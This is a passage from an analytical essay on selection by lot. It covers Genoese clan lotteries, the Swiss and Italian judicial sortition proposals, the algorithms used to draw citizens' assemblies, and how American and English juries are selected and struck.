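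Giving each clan an equal share of the seats made things slightly worse for the old nobles. Their largest clan, the Spinola, had 227 members, 200 of them old nobles, but got 14 seats, the same number as the 49 Vivaldi. A Spinola therefore had about a 6% chance of sitting on the council, compared with about 29% for a Vivaldi. Five clans consisted entirely of new nobles. But dropping the equal shares alone would not have helped the old nobles much, because a plain draw from the register would still have given the new nobles a majority about 91% of the time.

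The old nobles' only leverage was the rule that the Great Council needed a two-thirds majority for decisions other than appointments, because the new nobles had practically no chance of getting that many seats. But in the sixteenth century the council mainly made appointments.

Molinari's simulation describes what a disciplined majority could have done, but the Genoese soon prevented it. Within a few years, they had an unwritten rule that the dogeship alternated between the factions and each pair of new governors included one man from each faction. The few breaches of this rule caused turmoil. In 1547 a revision replaced some of the lots with votes, which created new tensions, and in 1576 the city abolished the system of 28 clans. The complicated rules had not protected the minority, so the city went back to dividing offices by agreement, as it had before 1528.

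### Vetting Swiss judges before a draw

Two recent proposals would have used lots to select people who were already professionally qualified. In Switzerland, Parliament elects federal judges to six-year terms and tries to give each party seats in proportion to its support. According to *Independent Selection of Judges via Competence Evaluation and Lot* (2021), by Anne Sanders and Elisabeth Faltinat on Verfassungsblog, the notice for each vacancy on the Federal Supreme Court names the party entitled to fill it, and nobody without a party has joined the court since 1943. Judges are also expected to pay their party a "mandate tax" of up to 20,000 francs a year.

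Under Switzerland's proposed "judge initiative", anyone could have applied to be a judge. An expert committee would have assessed applicants' professional and personal qualifications, and judges would have been drawn by lot from those it found suitable. According to the Swiss government's *Judge initiative* page, the courts would also have had to represent the official languages proportionally. Judges could have served until five years after retirement age without standing for re-election, and Parliament could have dismissed them only for serious misconduct or permanent incapacity. On 28 November 2021, 68.1% of voters rejected the plan.

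The government and Parliament had argued that the proposal would weaken the judges' democratic legitimacy, and that a random draw could pass over the best candidate. They also saw little need for it because all the judges had in practice won re-election. Sanders and Faltinat reply that having to stand for re-election can influence a judge even if nobody ever loses, and that parties had tried to put pressure on judges who departed from the party line. They think an expert examination would test competence better than party membership does. Parliament could still have formally elected whoever won the draw.

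They have the better argument on competence, at least if the vetting is good. The loss from drawing lots is then only the difference in competence between the best suitable candidate and an average one. But keeping that difference small requires a short shortlist, which gives the committee more power, as Sanders and Faltinat acknowledge. If the committee wants to appoint one particular woman, her chance is 10% when it has to put ten names into the draw and 33% when it has to put in three.

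The lot is much less effective against a preference for a type of candidate. If a committee wants any member of a certain party and can find eight of them for a list of ten, it succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the selector bias has then moved from Parliament to the committee, and lobbying would shift to whoever appoints the committee. A committee vetting Swiss judges can at least rely on broad agreement about what to look for, such as knowledge of the law, but a committee vetting people for an exclusion decision could not.

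Opponents also argued that a draw could not guarantee transparency about the judges' political and social attitudes. The existing system is openly partisan, but each judge's party is known, and the parties balance one another on the court. A draw would make judges less dependent on the parties, but it could leave the court unbalanced in ways that are harder to see.

### Drawing the overseers of Italian judges

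The Italian proposal concerned the High Council of the Judiciary, which manages the careers and discipline of judges and prosecutors. It would not have drawn judges by lot for trials. Judges and prosecutors elect two thirds of the council's members, and Parliament elects the rest from among law professors and experienced lawyers. In 2019 the Palamara affair exposed networks of judicial factions and politicians that had influenced the council's decisions. Carucci (2026) writes in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity?* that a later change to the council's electoral rules failed to solve the problem.

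Giorgia Meloni's government proposed replacing the elections with lots. It also wanted to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors, split the council in two, and move discipline to a new court with 15 members, 12 of them drawn by lot. In each new council, a draw among all judges or all prosecutors would have filled two thirds of the seats. The lay members would also have been drawn by lot, but only from a list compiled by Parliament.

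Supporters said that a draw would free the council from the factions of the National Association of Magistrates, which represents judges and prosecutors. The association, which led the campaign against the reform, replied that a draw would destroy members' accountability to the colleagues who elect them. The two claims partly describe the same effect, since a member who needs no votes owes nothing to a faction but also has less reason to answer to anyone else. Supporters did not see this as a loss because they thought the council performs administrative functions and should not be a parliament of judges.

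With selection by lot, a faction with 30% of the judges could still have expected about 30% of the judges' seats, but it could no longer have chosen which of its members got them or rewarded loyalty with a nomination. This would have addressed the kind of bargaining the Palamara affair revealed, but not the opinions that faction members share. Competence was probably a smaller concern than in a draw among ordinary citizens, since every judge and prosecutor has passed the same competitive examination. However, someone who is good at deciding contract disputes may still be bad at making decisions about colleagues' careers.

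The lay seats were the weaker part of the design. Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026), by Umberto Lattanzi and Giuseppe Martinico, notes that the text did not specify how long Parliament's list had to be or how minority parties would have a say in it. A list of ten names for ten seats would have left nothing to draw, and even with 100 names, the lot would only have picked among the governing majority's candidates if that majority had chosen the whole list. Carucci, who is sympathetic to the reform, also considers this uneven treatment of judges and lay members an unsolved problem, though she thinks ordinary legislation could have fixed it.

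In March 2026 Italians rejected the reform. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* puts the "no" vote at 53.75%, while other accounts give 53.2% or 53.3%. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of drawing lots, because they had to accept or reject all the changes together. They could not, for example, accept the draw but reject the separation of judges and prosecutors into two professions, or the reverse.

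Many people did not vote mainly on the reform's contents. Malfertheiner and Romero Caro (2026), in *The Lot against the Government?*, argue that the campaign became a referendum on Meloni's government more than on the technical question, and Lattanzi and Martinico found that the vote split largely along party lines. Carucci cites an analysis that attributes 60% of the "no" votes to a wish to preserve the original constitution. These findings don't imply that Italians like the idea of drawing officials by lot, and the 46% "yes" vote is equally weak evidence that they do.

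The Swiss vote is somewhat more informative, because the draw was central to the proposal and the margin was much larger. But this proposal, too, combined the draw with other changes. A voter who had no objection to the lottery might have voted against the proposal to keep Parliament's power to refuse a judge another term.

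## How members of citizens' assemblies are drawn

Swiss and Italian voters rejected lotteries for judicial posts, but governments increasingly use them to choose members of *citizens' assemblies*, temporary advisory panels of ordinary residents who study a public question and vote on recommendations. The lotteries usually have *quotas*, which set a minimum and a maximum number of members with a given trait. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such assemblies by 2021. Volunteers do not have to be certified as competent, unlike candidates under the Swiss proposal, whom a committee would have certified. But most people decline the invitation, and correcting for this makes the lottery a hard mathematical problem.

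### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

In 2019 six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. That November, Parliament sent letters to 30,000 randomly picked addresses, 80% from the whole of Royal Mail's national address file and 20% from the most deprived areas in the file, where fewer people tend to reply. Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at one of these addresses could volunteer, except for elected politicians, the staff of members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and employees of Parliament or a political party.

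The letters produced 1,748 volunteers, a response rate of 5.8%, which is normal for the UK. The volunteers reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and how much climate change concerned them. The Sortition Foundation, an independent organisation that recruits for assemblies, then used a computer to draw 110 of them, with at most one from any household. According to the Climate Assembly UK website, 105 were chosen so that as a group they matched the population as closely as possible on all seven traits. The other five were extra members from groups that were very small or likely to drop out, including people with little concern about the climate. When someone withdrew before the first weekend, the organisers looked for the closest match among the remaining volunteers, and 108 people eventually attended.

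Sending the letters is harder in Germany, where each municipality keeps its own population register and organisers have to apply to each one separately. For a 2023 assembly on nutrition, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. They could not draw 80 places in proportion to population and send 250 letters to each, because the smallest German municipality has nine inhabitants. They had to relax the conditions on the number of letters and municipalities, but *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing the letters more flexibly can satisfy all three conditions.

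### What demographic quotas miss

If everyone accepted the invitation, a panel of 110 people drawn at random would resemble the population, apart from chance variation. But volunteers differ systematically from the population. Graduates, for example, are more likely to accept, and people who care about the topic probably are too. Suppose half the population is very concerned about climate change, and 8% of this half accept, compared with 4% of the other half. Two thirds of the volunteers would then be very concerned, and a random draw of 110 volunteers would include about 73 very concerned people instead of 55.

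Quotas on age or education correct this only to the extent that concern varies with age or education. If concerned people are twice as likely to accept at every age and level of education, the organisers can match the census perfectly and still get about 73 very concerned members. Climate Assembly UK avoided this with a quota on concern itself, based on an Ipsos MORI poll. In the poll, 52% of people were very concerned, compared with 49% of the members. The match was looser among the unconcerned. Sixteen of the 108 members were "not very concerned" (15%, against 9% in the poll), but only three were "not at all concerned" (3%, against 5%).

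Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether other quotas could replace a quota on climate concern. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each set of quotas. For each panel, they calculated the share of seats that would have to go to different people for its climate views to match the pool's. The average was 9.4%, or just under four seats, for random draws without quotas. It was 9.5% with quotas on seven demographic traits and 9.1% when party quotas were added, although party and climate concern were moderately correlated. A direct quota on concern reduced it to 3.5%, or about one and a half seats.

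This experiment compared the panels with the pool, not with the public, so it measured imbalance that arises by chance in the draw. It did not directly test how well demographic quotas correct a pool that is already skewed. But it does show that quotas on characteristics moderately correlated with a trait are a poor substitute for a quota on the trait itself.

### Why quotas make chances unequal

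A selection method starts with a pool of *n* volunteers, a panel size *k*, and a lower and an upper quota for each trait. Call a panel valid if it has *k* members and meets every quota. The method assigns a probability λ(P) to each valid panel P, and these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's selection probability is then

π(i) = the sum of λ(P) over all valid panels P that include volunteer i.

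When *k* members are drawn from *n* volunteers, the volunteers' selection probabilities add up to *k*, so the average is *k*/*n*. For Climate Assembly UK, the average was 110/1,748, or about 6.3%.

A pool of 11 people might contain six older graduates, two younger graduates, two older non-graduates and one younger non-graduate. The organisers want a panel of two, with one graduate and one non-graduate, and one older and one younger person. If everyone had an equal chance, each person's would be 2/11, or about 18%. But the eight graduates share one seat, so their chances must average 1/8, or 12.5%. The three non-graduates share the other seat, so theirs must average 1/3, or about 33%.

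Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas. Six possible panels pair an older graduate with the younger non-graduate, and four pair a younger graduate with an older non-graduate. The quotas don't determine how likely each of the ten panels should be.

### Raising the lowest chances first

Before 2021, organisers mostly used programs that picked members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. Finding even one panel that meets the quotas is computationally hard in general, and nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being selected. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that such programs guarantee volunteers no minimum chance.

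Flanigan and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Leximin, which makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, no method can give every graduate more than a 12.5% chance, and Leximin gives each of them exactly 12.5%. The six older graduates can each sit only with the younger non-graduate, so that person's chance is six times 12.5%, or 75%. Everyone else has a 12.5% chance.

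A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm builds up a short list of them:

1. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest probabilities for that list.
2. It searches for the valid panel that would improve fairness most if it joined the list, which will usually be one with several people whose chances are still low.
3. It adds this panel, recalculates the probabilities and searches again.
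4. When the best panel it can find is already on the list, no other method can do better, and the algorithm draws one panel using the final probabilities.

A lottery among a small number of panels can be as fair as one among all possible panels. Fairness here depends only on each person's chance of being selected, and a theorem of geometry guarantees that a small number of panels can produce any achievable set of chances.

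The researchers compared Leximin with the Sortition Foundation's earlier program, which they call Legacy, using data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, Legacy gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In one assembly, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer's chance under Legacy was at most 0.03%. Leximin raised the minimum to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under Leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average.

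The volunteers whom the selection algorithm Legacy rarely chose had many traits that were common among volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues argue that such people's greater likelihood of volunteering could not make up for their low chance of selection. The lowest chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average, so a person would have to be more than a hundred times as likely as average to accept an invitation. Since only 2–5% of invitees accept, that would require a probability of at least 200%, which is impossible.

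Leximin equalises chances of selection only among volunteers. The method in the 2020 paper was meant to equalise them across the whole population, but it relied on assumptions that Flanigan and colleagues consider incompatible with current practice.

### Making every valid panel equally likely

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, pursue a different goal. Their algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability, which makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas allow. It is equivalent to drawing *k* volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw happens to satisfy them all. That would take hopelessly long with real quotas, so the algorithm counts panels instead. It goes through the volunteers one by one and includes each with a probability equal to the share of the remaining valid panels that contain them. In the example,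 six of the ten panels include the younger non-graduate, so he gets in with a probability of 60%. If he does, each older graduate has a one in six chance of joining him.

| Group in the example | Volunteers | Chance under Leximin | Chance under MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older graduates | 6 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Younger graduates | 2 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Older non-graduates | 2 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Younger non-graduate | 1 | 75% | 60% |

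When there are many quotas, even the counting takes too much memory, so the algorithm counts with only some of the quotas and discards any panel that breaks the others. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies within 20 minutes. The eight assemblies where it failed all had quotas on at least eight kinds of trait.

The next table compares four methods, including Goldilocks, a variant of Leximin that is also designed to keep the highest chances of selection down. The figures are averages over 47 assemblies, except in the last column, where they are averages over 39. The last column gives scores for how many different combinations of traits appear on a panel.

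| Method | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Inequality (Gini) | Variety of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 | 0.908 |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 | 0.830 |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 | 0.914 |

MaxEntropy is less fair to individuals than Leximin but produces more varied panels. The difference in variety seems to come from Leximin's short list of panels. In the example, Leximin could always pair the first younger graduate with the first older non-graduate, and the second of each together. Everyone's chance would be the same as if it used all four combinations, but two could never occur. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one kind of quota at a time and checked how often panels satisfied it anyway. For many of the removed quotas, no panel on Leximin's list did.

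They also built a hybrid that aims for Leximin's selection probabilities but otherwise randomises as much as possible. Its variety score was 0.910, almost the same as MaxEntropy's, so a method can give people fair chances and still produce varied panels. However, the hybrid is slow. With Leximin's probabilities as the target, it ran on only 48 of the 86 assemblies, and in some cases it ran out of time long before reaching those probabilities.

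De Azevedo and Gölz argue that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder. This is true of the panel as a whole, but under all four methods, at least half of the 47 assemblies had a volunteer whose chance of selection was practically 100%. Someone who had seen the volunteers' forms and the quotas could have identified a future member before the draw.

### Lying on the form

Volunteers report their own characteristics, so they can also lie to improve their chances. If one of the older graduates in the example claims to be a younger non-graduate, that group appears to have two members, and the liar's chance of selection rises to about 36% under either algorithm.

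The methods differ more in large pools. De Azevedo and Gölz cite an earlier proof that, as the pool grows, volunteers who lie about their traits can raise their chances under Leximin by almost 100 percentage points. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that Leximin raises low chances without regard to how high the others get, so someone who claims a rare combination of traits can be almost certain of a seat. Under some assumptions about the pool, MaxEntropy is proven to do about as well as any method can at limiting one liar's gain, the harm to honest volunteers, and the number of seats that a coordinated group can capture.

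Organisers can check someone's age or address against documents, but not their attitudes. Few people would bother to lie for £150 a weekend and a say in climate advice, but an exclusion decision would give them a much stronger motive.

### Drawing one of a thousand panels in public

Very few people can verify an algorithm like Leximin, so organisers have tried to make the final draw visible. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted Leximin's probabilities into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew three digits with lottery machines to choose one. Volunteers could look up how many panels included them, so someone on 80 panels could see that their chance of selection was 8%.

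Germany's nutrition assembly used the same format. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) reports that 2,220 of 19,327 invitees volunteered, and that an algorithm made 1,000 panels of 160 people, using quotas that covered attitudes to vegan and vegetarian food. On 21 July 2023 the president of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, drew panel number 187 while the volunteers watched live.

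A public draw like this prevents an official from choosing among the 1,000 panels, but it can't show that the list of panels was compiled honestly. If an organiser dropped every panel that included an outspoken opponent, the opponent would find that she was on none of the remaining panels, but she could not tell whether the quotas were the reason. To rule out such tampering, someone independent would need to rerun the algorithm on the volunteers' data, which are private.

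MaxEntropy is harder to present this way because it spreads its probability over an enormous number of panels. Organisers can draw from a sample of these panels, but the chances that volunteers see are then only approximate. For a pool of 1,000 volunteers, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate that a list of 10,000 panels has a 99% probability of keeping the error in every volunteer's chance below 2.5 percentage points. By the same formula, a list of 1,000 panels guarantees only a limit of about 8 points, which is more than many volunteers' whole chance of selection.

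### Replacing members who drop out

A panel that meets its quotas when it is drawn may not meet them when it convenes, because some members drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates across 22 Canadian and three American assemblies. Some organisers draw a second panel as alternates, while others add members from groups in which they expect dropouts.

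Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. On data from real assemblies, this kept panels more representative than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates. However, alternates are no longer chosen by lottery, since the same data always lead to the same choice unless there is a tie.

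Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, confirmed on real data that the method often gives people a 100% chance of selection. They also warn that its estimates may be poor, and that an error of 10 percentage points could, at worst, make the final panel miss a quota by a factor of two. Their own algorithm selects a panel that should withstand even an unfavourable pattern of dropouts, and it lets organisers set a minimum and a maximum chance of selection for every volunteer. As these limits move closer together, the final panel's deviation from its quotas grows roughly linearly. Preparing for too unfavourable a pattern also tended to give worse results than preparing for too mild a one.

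Long-running panels have the same problem after they start. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel that lost members and recruited seven replacements through market research methods, looking for people with the missing traits. That is harmless in a study of energy policy, but in an exclusion decision, whoever found the seven replacements could decide the result, and a faction could change the panel by scaring members into leaving.

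### Quotas for value systems

An assembly deciding on exclusion would need quotas on values more than a climate assembly needs them on climate concern, because people with strong views about abhorrent doctrines would probably be the keenest to volunteer. The energy panel had quotas on both political views and climate concern, and its organisers say that few assemblies balance political views. There is some public demand for that balance. When Kalayci and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better, agreement on party mattered most and agreement on climate second, ahead of every demographic trait. But people who want a like-minded member may want an advocate rather than an impartial judge.

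People would also gain the most by lying under such quotas. Suppose a small sect makes up 2% of the population, and a panel of 100 reserves two seats for it. If only three genuine members volunteer, each has a two in three chance of a seat. Three opponents who falsely claimed to belong to the sect would reduce this to one in three and could expect to take one of the two seats, while the panel would still appear balanced.

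Somebody would also have to write the quotas. Once the pool is fixed, MaxEntropy leaves the organisers no other discretion, so any argument would be about the quotas. For age or education, organisers can copy the proportions from a census. For climate concern, a polling company had already asked a standard question with four answers. Value systems have no standard list of categories, and a different list produces a different panel. If religious believers are a single category, all its seats can go to members of the largest denomination, whereas a list of forty denominations guarantees seats to some very small ones.

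Organisers could publish the categories before sending any invitations and take the proportions from someone else's poll. This would stop them from adjusting the quotas to suit the volunteers they got. However, the pollster would still decide which value systems to list by name and which to put under "other", a category that had one seat in Climate Assembly UK.

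## Removing biased jurors after the draw

Common-law courts remove unsuitable jurors after the draw, whereas citizens' assemblies build quotas into the draw itself. A *strike* is the removal of a drawn juror. A strike *for cause* needs a reason that the judge accepts, such as friendship with the defendant, while a *peremptory* strike needs no reason. Strikes can remove jurors with personal stakes or prejudices, which a lottery does not screen for, but they also let someone choose among the jurors again.

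### From the master list to the jury box

American courts differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps, according to *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010):

1. The court compiles a master list of residents, often from voter rolls, driving licences or both.
2. It picks names from the list at random and sends each person a summons.
3. It excuses some people, for example because of illness.
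4. A group of perhaps 30, called the *venire*, enters the courtroom for a particular trial.
5. The judge, the lawyers or both question the venire.
6. The judge removes people for cause, usually without any limit on the number.
7. The prosecution and the defence each use a fixed number of peremptory strikes.
8. The people who are left form a jury of six to twelve, plus one or two alternates.

Anwar and colleagues cite an estimate that these courts summon 32 million people a year and seat 1.5 million, or about one in 21. Most of that reduction therefore happens outside the lottery, and even innocent rules can skew who ends up serving. The federal court in Connecticut once let doctors, dentists, nurses, lawyers, clergy and schoolteachers ask to be excused. In the two Florida counties that Anwar and colleagues studied, jurors whose employers did not pay them received $15 a day for the first three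 days, so serving cost a waiter more than a salaried manager. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, a later paper by the same researchers (Hjalmarsson, Bayer and Anwar), found that people from mostly white, high-income neighbourhoods were substantially over-represented on juries in Harris County, Texas.

### How Hartford disappeared from the pool

The list of potential jurors can also be wrong. In 1992 Luis Colon Osorio, charged with failing to appear in court, challenged how a federal court in Connecticut had selected the grand jury that indicted him. (A grand jury decides whether to bring charges.) The ruling by Daly (1992), in *United States v. Osorio*, describes what went wrong.

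The court's Hartford division covered 84 towns, and a random tenth of each town's registered voters was supposed to go into the master list. A computer centre at Yale University merged the names, about 68,000, and drew roughly 1,500 of them about twice a year. By 1992 the court had sent out 4,631 questionnaires, but none went to anyone in Hartford or New Britain. These were the two largest cities in the division, and together they had about a sixth of its population and roughly two thirds of its Black and Hispanic adults.

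New Britain's voters were missing because its paper list had vanished before anyone typed it in. Hartford's absence was harder to explain, because about 5,500 of its residents were in the computer. The man who ran the draws testified that they were missing by chance. A statistical test put the probability of that happening by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁴, and Daly did not believe his explanation, though nobody could yet offer a better one. It later emerged that the program had read the "d" in "Hartford" as meaning that the person was deceased (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020).

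As a result, 3.1% of the people qualified to serve were Black, compared with 6.3% of the division's adults, and 0.8% were Hispanic, compared with 5.1%. The government argued that the error had not hurt Osorio because his own venire of 50 had included one Black and two Hispanic members. Daly replied that the Constitution guarantees a fair opportunity for a representative jury, whatever a particular draw produces. She dismissed the indictment without requiring Osorio to prove that anyone meant to exclude the two cities. In *U.S. v. Jackman* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found another violation in a procedure that court clerks had adopted to fix the problem.

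Someone watching the draw would not have noticed the error. Lawyers found it more than two and a half years after the computer centre received the lists, when they got permission to examine the questionnaires and compared them with the census. Anyone who holds a lottery for something more important than a grand jury should make that comparison before the draw.

### One Black member of the venire

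Strikes make it hard to measure how a jury's composition affects its verdicts. If prosecutors try hardest to remove Black jurors when their evidence is weak, all-white juries will hear many weak cases, and their conviction rates will be misleading. Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing venires, the groups of people from which juries are chosen, instead of juries. The makeup of a venire on a given day is close to random and is settled before lawyers can strike anyone.

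The researchers analysed 712 felony trials from 2000 to 2010 in Sarasota and Lake counties, which recorded the race of everyone in the venire. Juries had six members, and the average venire had 27. Fewer than 5% of eligible jurors were Black, so 36% of venires had no Black members. To check that the venires were random, the researchers tested 84 possible links between the make-up of a venire and the features of its case. Five were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

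When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, they convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants. Because the conviction rate for white defendants was higher with a Black member in the pool, the effect was not simply greater leniency.

The estimate of a 15-point gap is imprecise because only about 120 Black and 140 white defendants faced an all-white venire. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 26 points. The court records also don't include the strength of the evidence, so nobody can tell which of the four conviction rates was right. But the Texas study found a similar pattern. Black defendants there were more likely to be convicted, and received longer sentences, when more jurors came from the over-represented neighbourhoods.

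The effect in Florida was surprisingly large, given that a Black juror or alternate was seated in only 28% of the trials. Anwar and colleagues think the strikes explain much of the effect. A prosecutor who uses one of his six strikes on a Black woman he expects to favour the defence can't use it on a white man with the same leanings, so the white man serves. People in the jury pool can therefore influence a verdict even if they never serve on the jury.

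### What the English studies could detect

Cheryl Thomas, a legal scholar at University College London, found more reassuring results in England and Wales, where juries have 12 members from the electoral register and Parliament abolished peremptory strikes in 1988. In studies published in 2007 and 2010, she showed real jurors a filmed trial of a man accused of punching another outside a bar. She kept the evidence the same but varied the race of the defendant and the victim. Some 27 juries in London and 41 all-white juries in Nottingham and Winchester watched the film. The all-white juries were no more likely to convict a Black or Asian defendant than a white one.

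This design controls for the strength of the evidence, which the Florida study could not do, but the jurors knew they were in a study, and it used only one case. Lever (2015), in *Democracy, Epistemology and the Problem of All-White Juries*, notes that the real jury in that case failed to agree, as did about half of the experimental juries, so results from it may be weak evidence about ordinary trials. She adds that individual jurors were more willing to convict the white defendant than the Black one, and thinks they were trying to be fair to people who suffer discrimination. Jurors might try less hard when no researcher is watching.

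Cheryl Thomas also analysed real verdicts. The table shows her figures for 2006 to 2008 beside those from Florida. Her figures are as reported by the barrister Leslie Thomas in *Do We Need Juries?* (2022).

| Trials | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, all-white venire | 81% | 66% | 15 points |
| Florida, at least one Black person in the venire | 71% | 73% | −2 points |
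| Florida, all trials | 74.5% | 70.2% | 4 points |
| England and Wales, all juries | 67% | 63% | 4 points |

The two countries count convictions differently, so their rates are not comparable, but the gaps are still informative. Florida's overall gap was four points, but the gap was much larger among defendants who faced all-white venires. England's overall gap was also about four points, and it could hide a similar pattern because the English figures do not separate all-white juries from mixed ones. Many Black defendants are tried in London, where juries are often mixed, so the national average would dilute any bias among juries elsewhere. Later data, covering more than 390,000 jury decisions up to 2014, showed conviction rates of 66% to 68% for white, Black, Asian and mixed-race defendants. The smaller gap is encouraging, but these rates are also averages over all juries.

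Leslie Thomas adds that equal conviction rates need not be fair. Black people made up 14% of defendants in jury verdicts but 3% of the population. If the police and prosecutors bring weaker cases against them, an unbiased jury should convict them less often than other people. So Cheryl Thomas goes too far when she claims, in the Ministry of Justice's *Ground-breaking research finds juries are fair and effective*, that her results "should lay to rest any lingering concerns" about racially balanced juries. The English studies are some evidence against a large bias, and the Florida study is fairly good evidence of one in two counties with small juries and many strikes.

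Lever thinks the arrangement would be unjust even if every verdict were fair. In 79% of Crown Courts, ethnic minorities are too small a share of the local population for mixed juries to be likely, so many willing citizens rarely see people like themselves take part in judging. English judges can't correct this by assembling a multiracial jury themselves, because the Court of Appeal ruled in 1989 that they have no power to do so.

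### Strikes without a reason

American lawyers have often used peremptory strikes to remove people because of their race. In the Alabama trial of Albert Jefferson, the prosecutor struck 24 of the 26 Black prospective jurors. Long afterwards, the defence discovered that the prosecution had classed jurors as strong, medium, weak or black.

In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Supreme Court held that striking jurors for their race was unconstitutional, but it required defendants to show that prosecutors did it systematically across the county. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) let defendants rely on evidence from their own trial. If the strikes look suspicious, the prosecutor must give a reason that has nothing to do with race, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Later rulings applied the same test to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

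Lawyers can easily think of an acceptable reason for a strike, though. Studies that Anwar and colleagues cite still find that prosecutors strike Black people more often and defence lawyers strike white people more often. In two of these studies, the strikes cancelled out and left the racial composition of juries unchanged, but the Black and white jurors who remain may hold different opinions from those who were struck. *Batson* lets lawyers strike people for most opinions, including some that are closely tied to race. Strikes against people who distrust the police, for example, remove a disproportionate number of Black and Latino jurors.

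Arizona's Supreme Court went further and abolished peremptory strikes in all trials from January 2022, making Arizona the first state to do so. If the two sides' strikes had been cancelling out, this should have little effect on the racial balance of juries. Juries should include more people with strong views, because neither side can remove the jurors it fears most unless the judge agrees. Changes in Arizona's conviction rates would be hard to interpret, since the pandemic had disrupted its courts just before the reform.

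Abolishing peremptory strikes also leaves in place strikes for cause, which the judge decides. *Race and the Jury*, a report by the Equal Justice Initiative, a campaign group, finds that these strikes also disproportionately remove people of colour, according to Leslie Thomas's summary. Other remedies do not involve removing jurors. For instance, *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) discusses instructions that warn jurors about specific biases.

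### Juries without opponents of the death penalty

American courts also remove some people openly for their moral beliefs. In a capital case, the same jury usually decides both whether the defendant is guilty and whether to sentence him to death. Judges therefore strike for cause anyone whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent or substantially impair them from following the law on sentencing. The remaining jury is called death-qualified. The people removed are also excluded from deciding guilt, even if they could have done so fairly.

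In *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict and on the Quality of Deliberation*, Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984) showed 288 adults a film of a simulated murder trial. On the first ballot, about 78% of the 258 people who would have qualified as jurors voted guilty, compared with about 53% of the 30 whom a court would have removed. Because the second group was so small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 43 percentage points.

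The effect on a whole jury is smaller. A jury of 12 drawn from all 288 people starts with an average of 9.0 votes for guilt, and excluding the 30 opponents raises that to 9.3. But the researchers found that people on mixed juries were more critical of the witnesses and remembered the evidence better, so the change in votes may understate the loss from excluding opponents.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of evidence in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). An Arkansas judge had removed eight prospective jurors who said they could not vote for a death sentence. The resulting jury convicted Ardia McCree of murder but gave him life imprisonment, and he argued that the jury had been biased towards conviction. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. It criticised the studies, partly because only one of the six most relevant had tried to exclude people who would refuse to convict anyone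 in a capital case. It also held that his argument would fail even if the studies were right.

The Court held that only the venire, not the jury, has to be a cross-section of the community. Even if the requirement did apply to juries, it said, opponents of the death penalty would not count as a distinctive group as women or Black people do, because they are defined by an attitude that would keep them from doing a juror's duty. The Court also said that a jury is impartial if each member will apply the law conscientiously, and that the same 12 people could have been drawn by chance without anyone calling them biased.

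This last argument is weak, because a loaded die is still unfair when it lands on a number that a fair die could have rolled. Daly took the opposite view in *Osorio*, reasoning that a procedure that systematically excludes people is unacceptable even when it happens to produce a balanced venire. The Court's point about duty is stronger. A legislature had already decided that some murderers may be executed, and jurors who will not apply that law are refusing to do part of their job.

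### Striking or seating the accused

A panel deciding whether to exclude a value system would face a harder version of this problem. If the organisers remove that system's adherents, its opponents will judge it, but if the adherents stay, some members will be ruling on their own share of the future.

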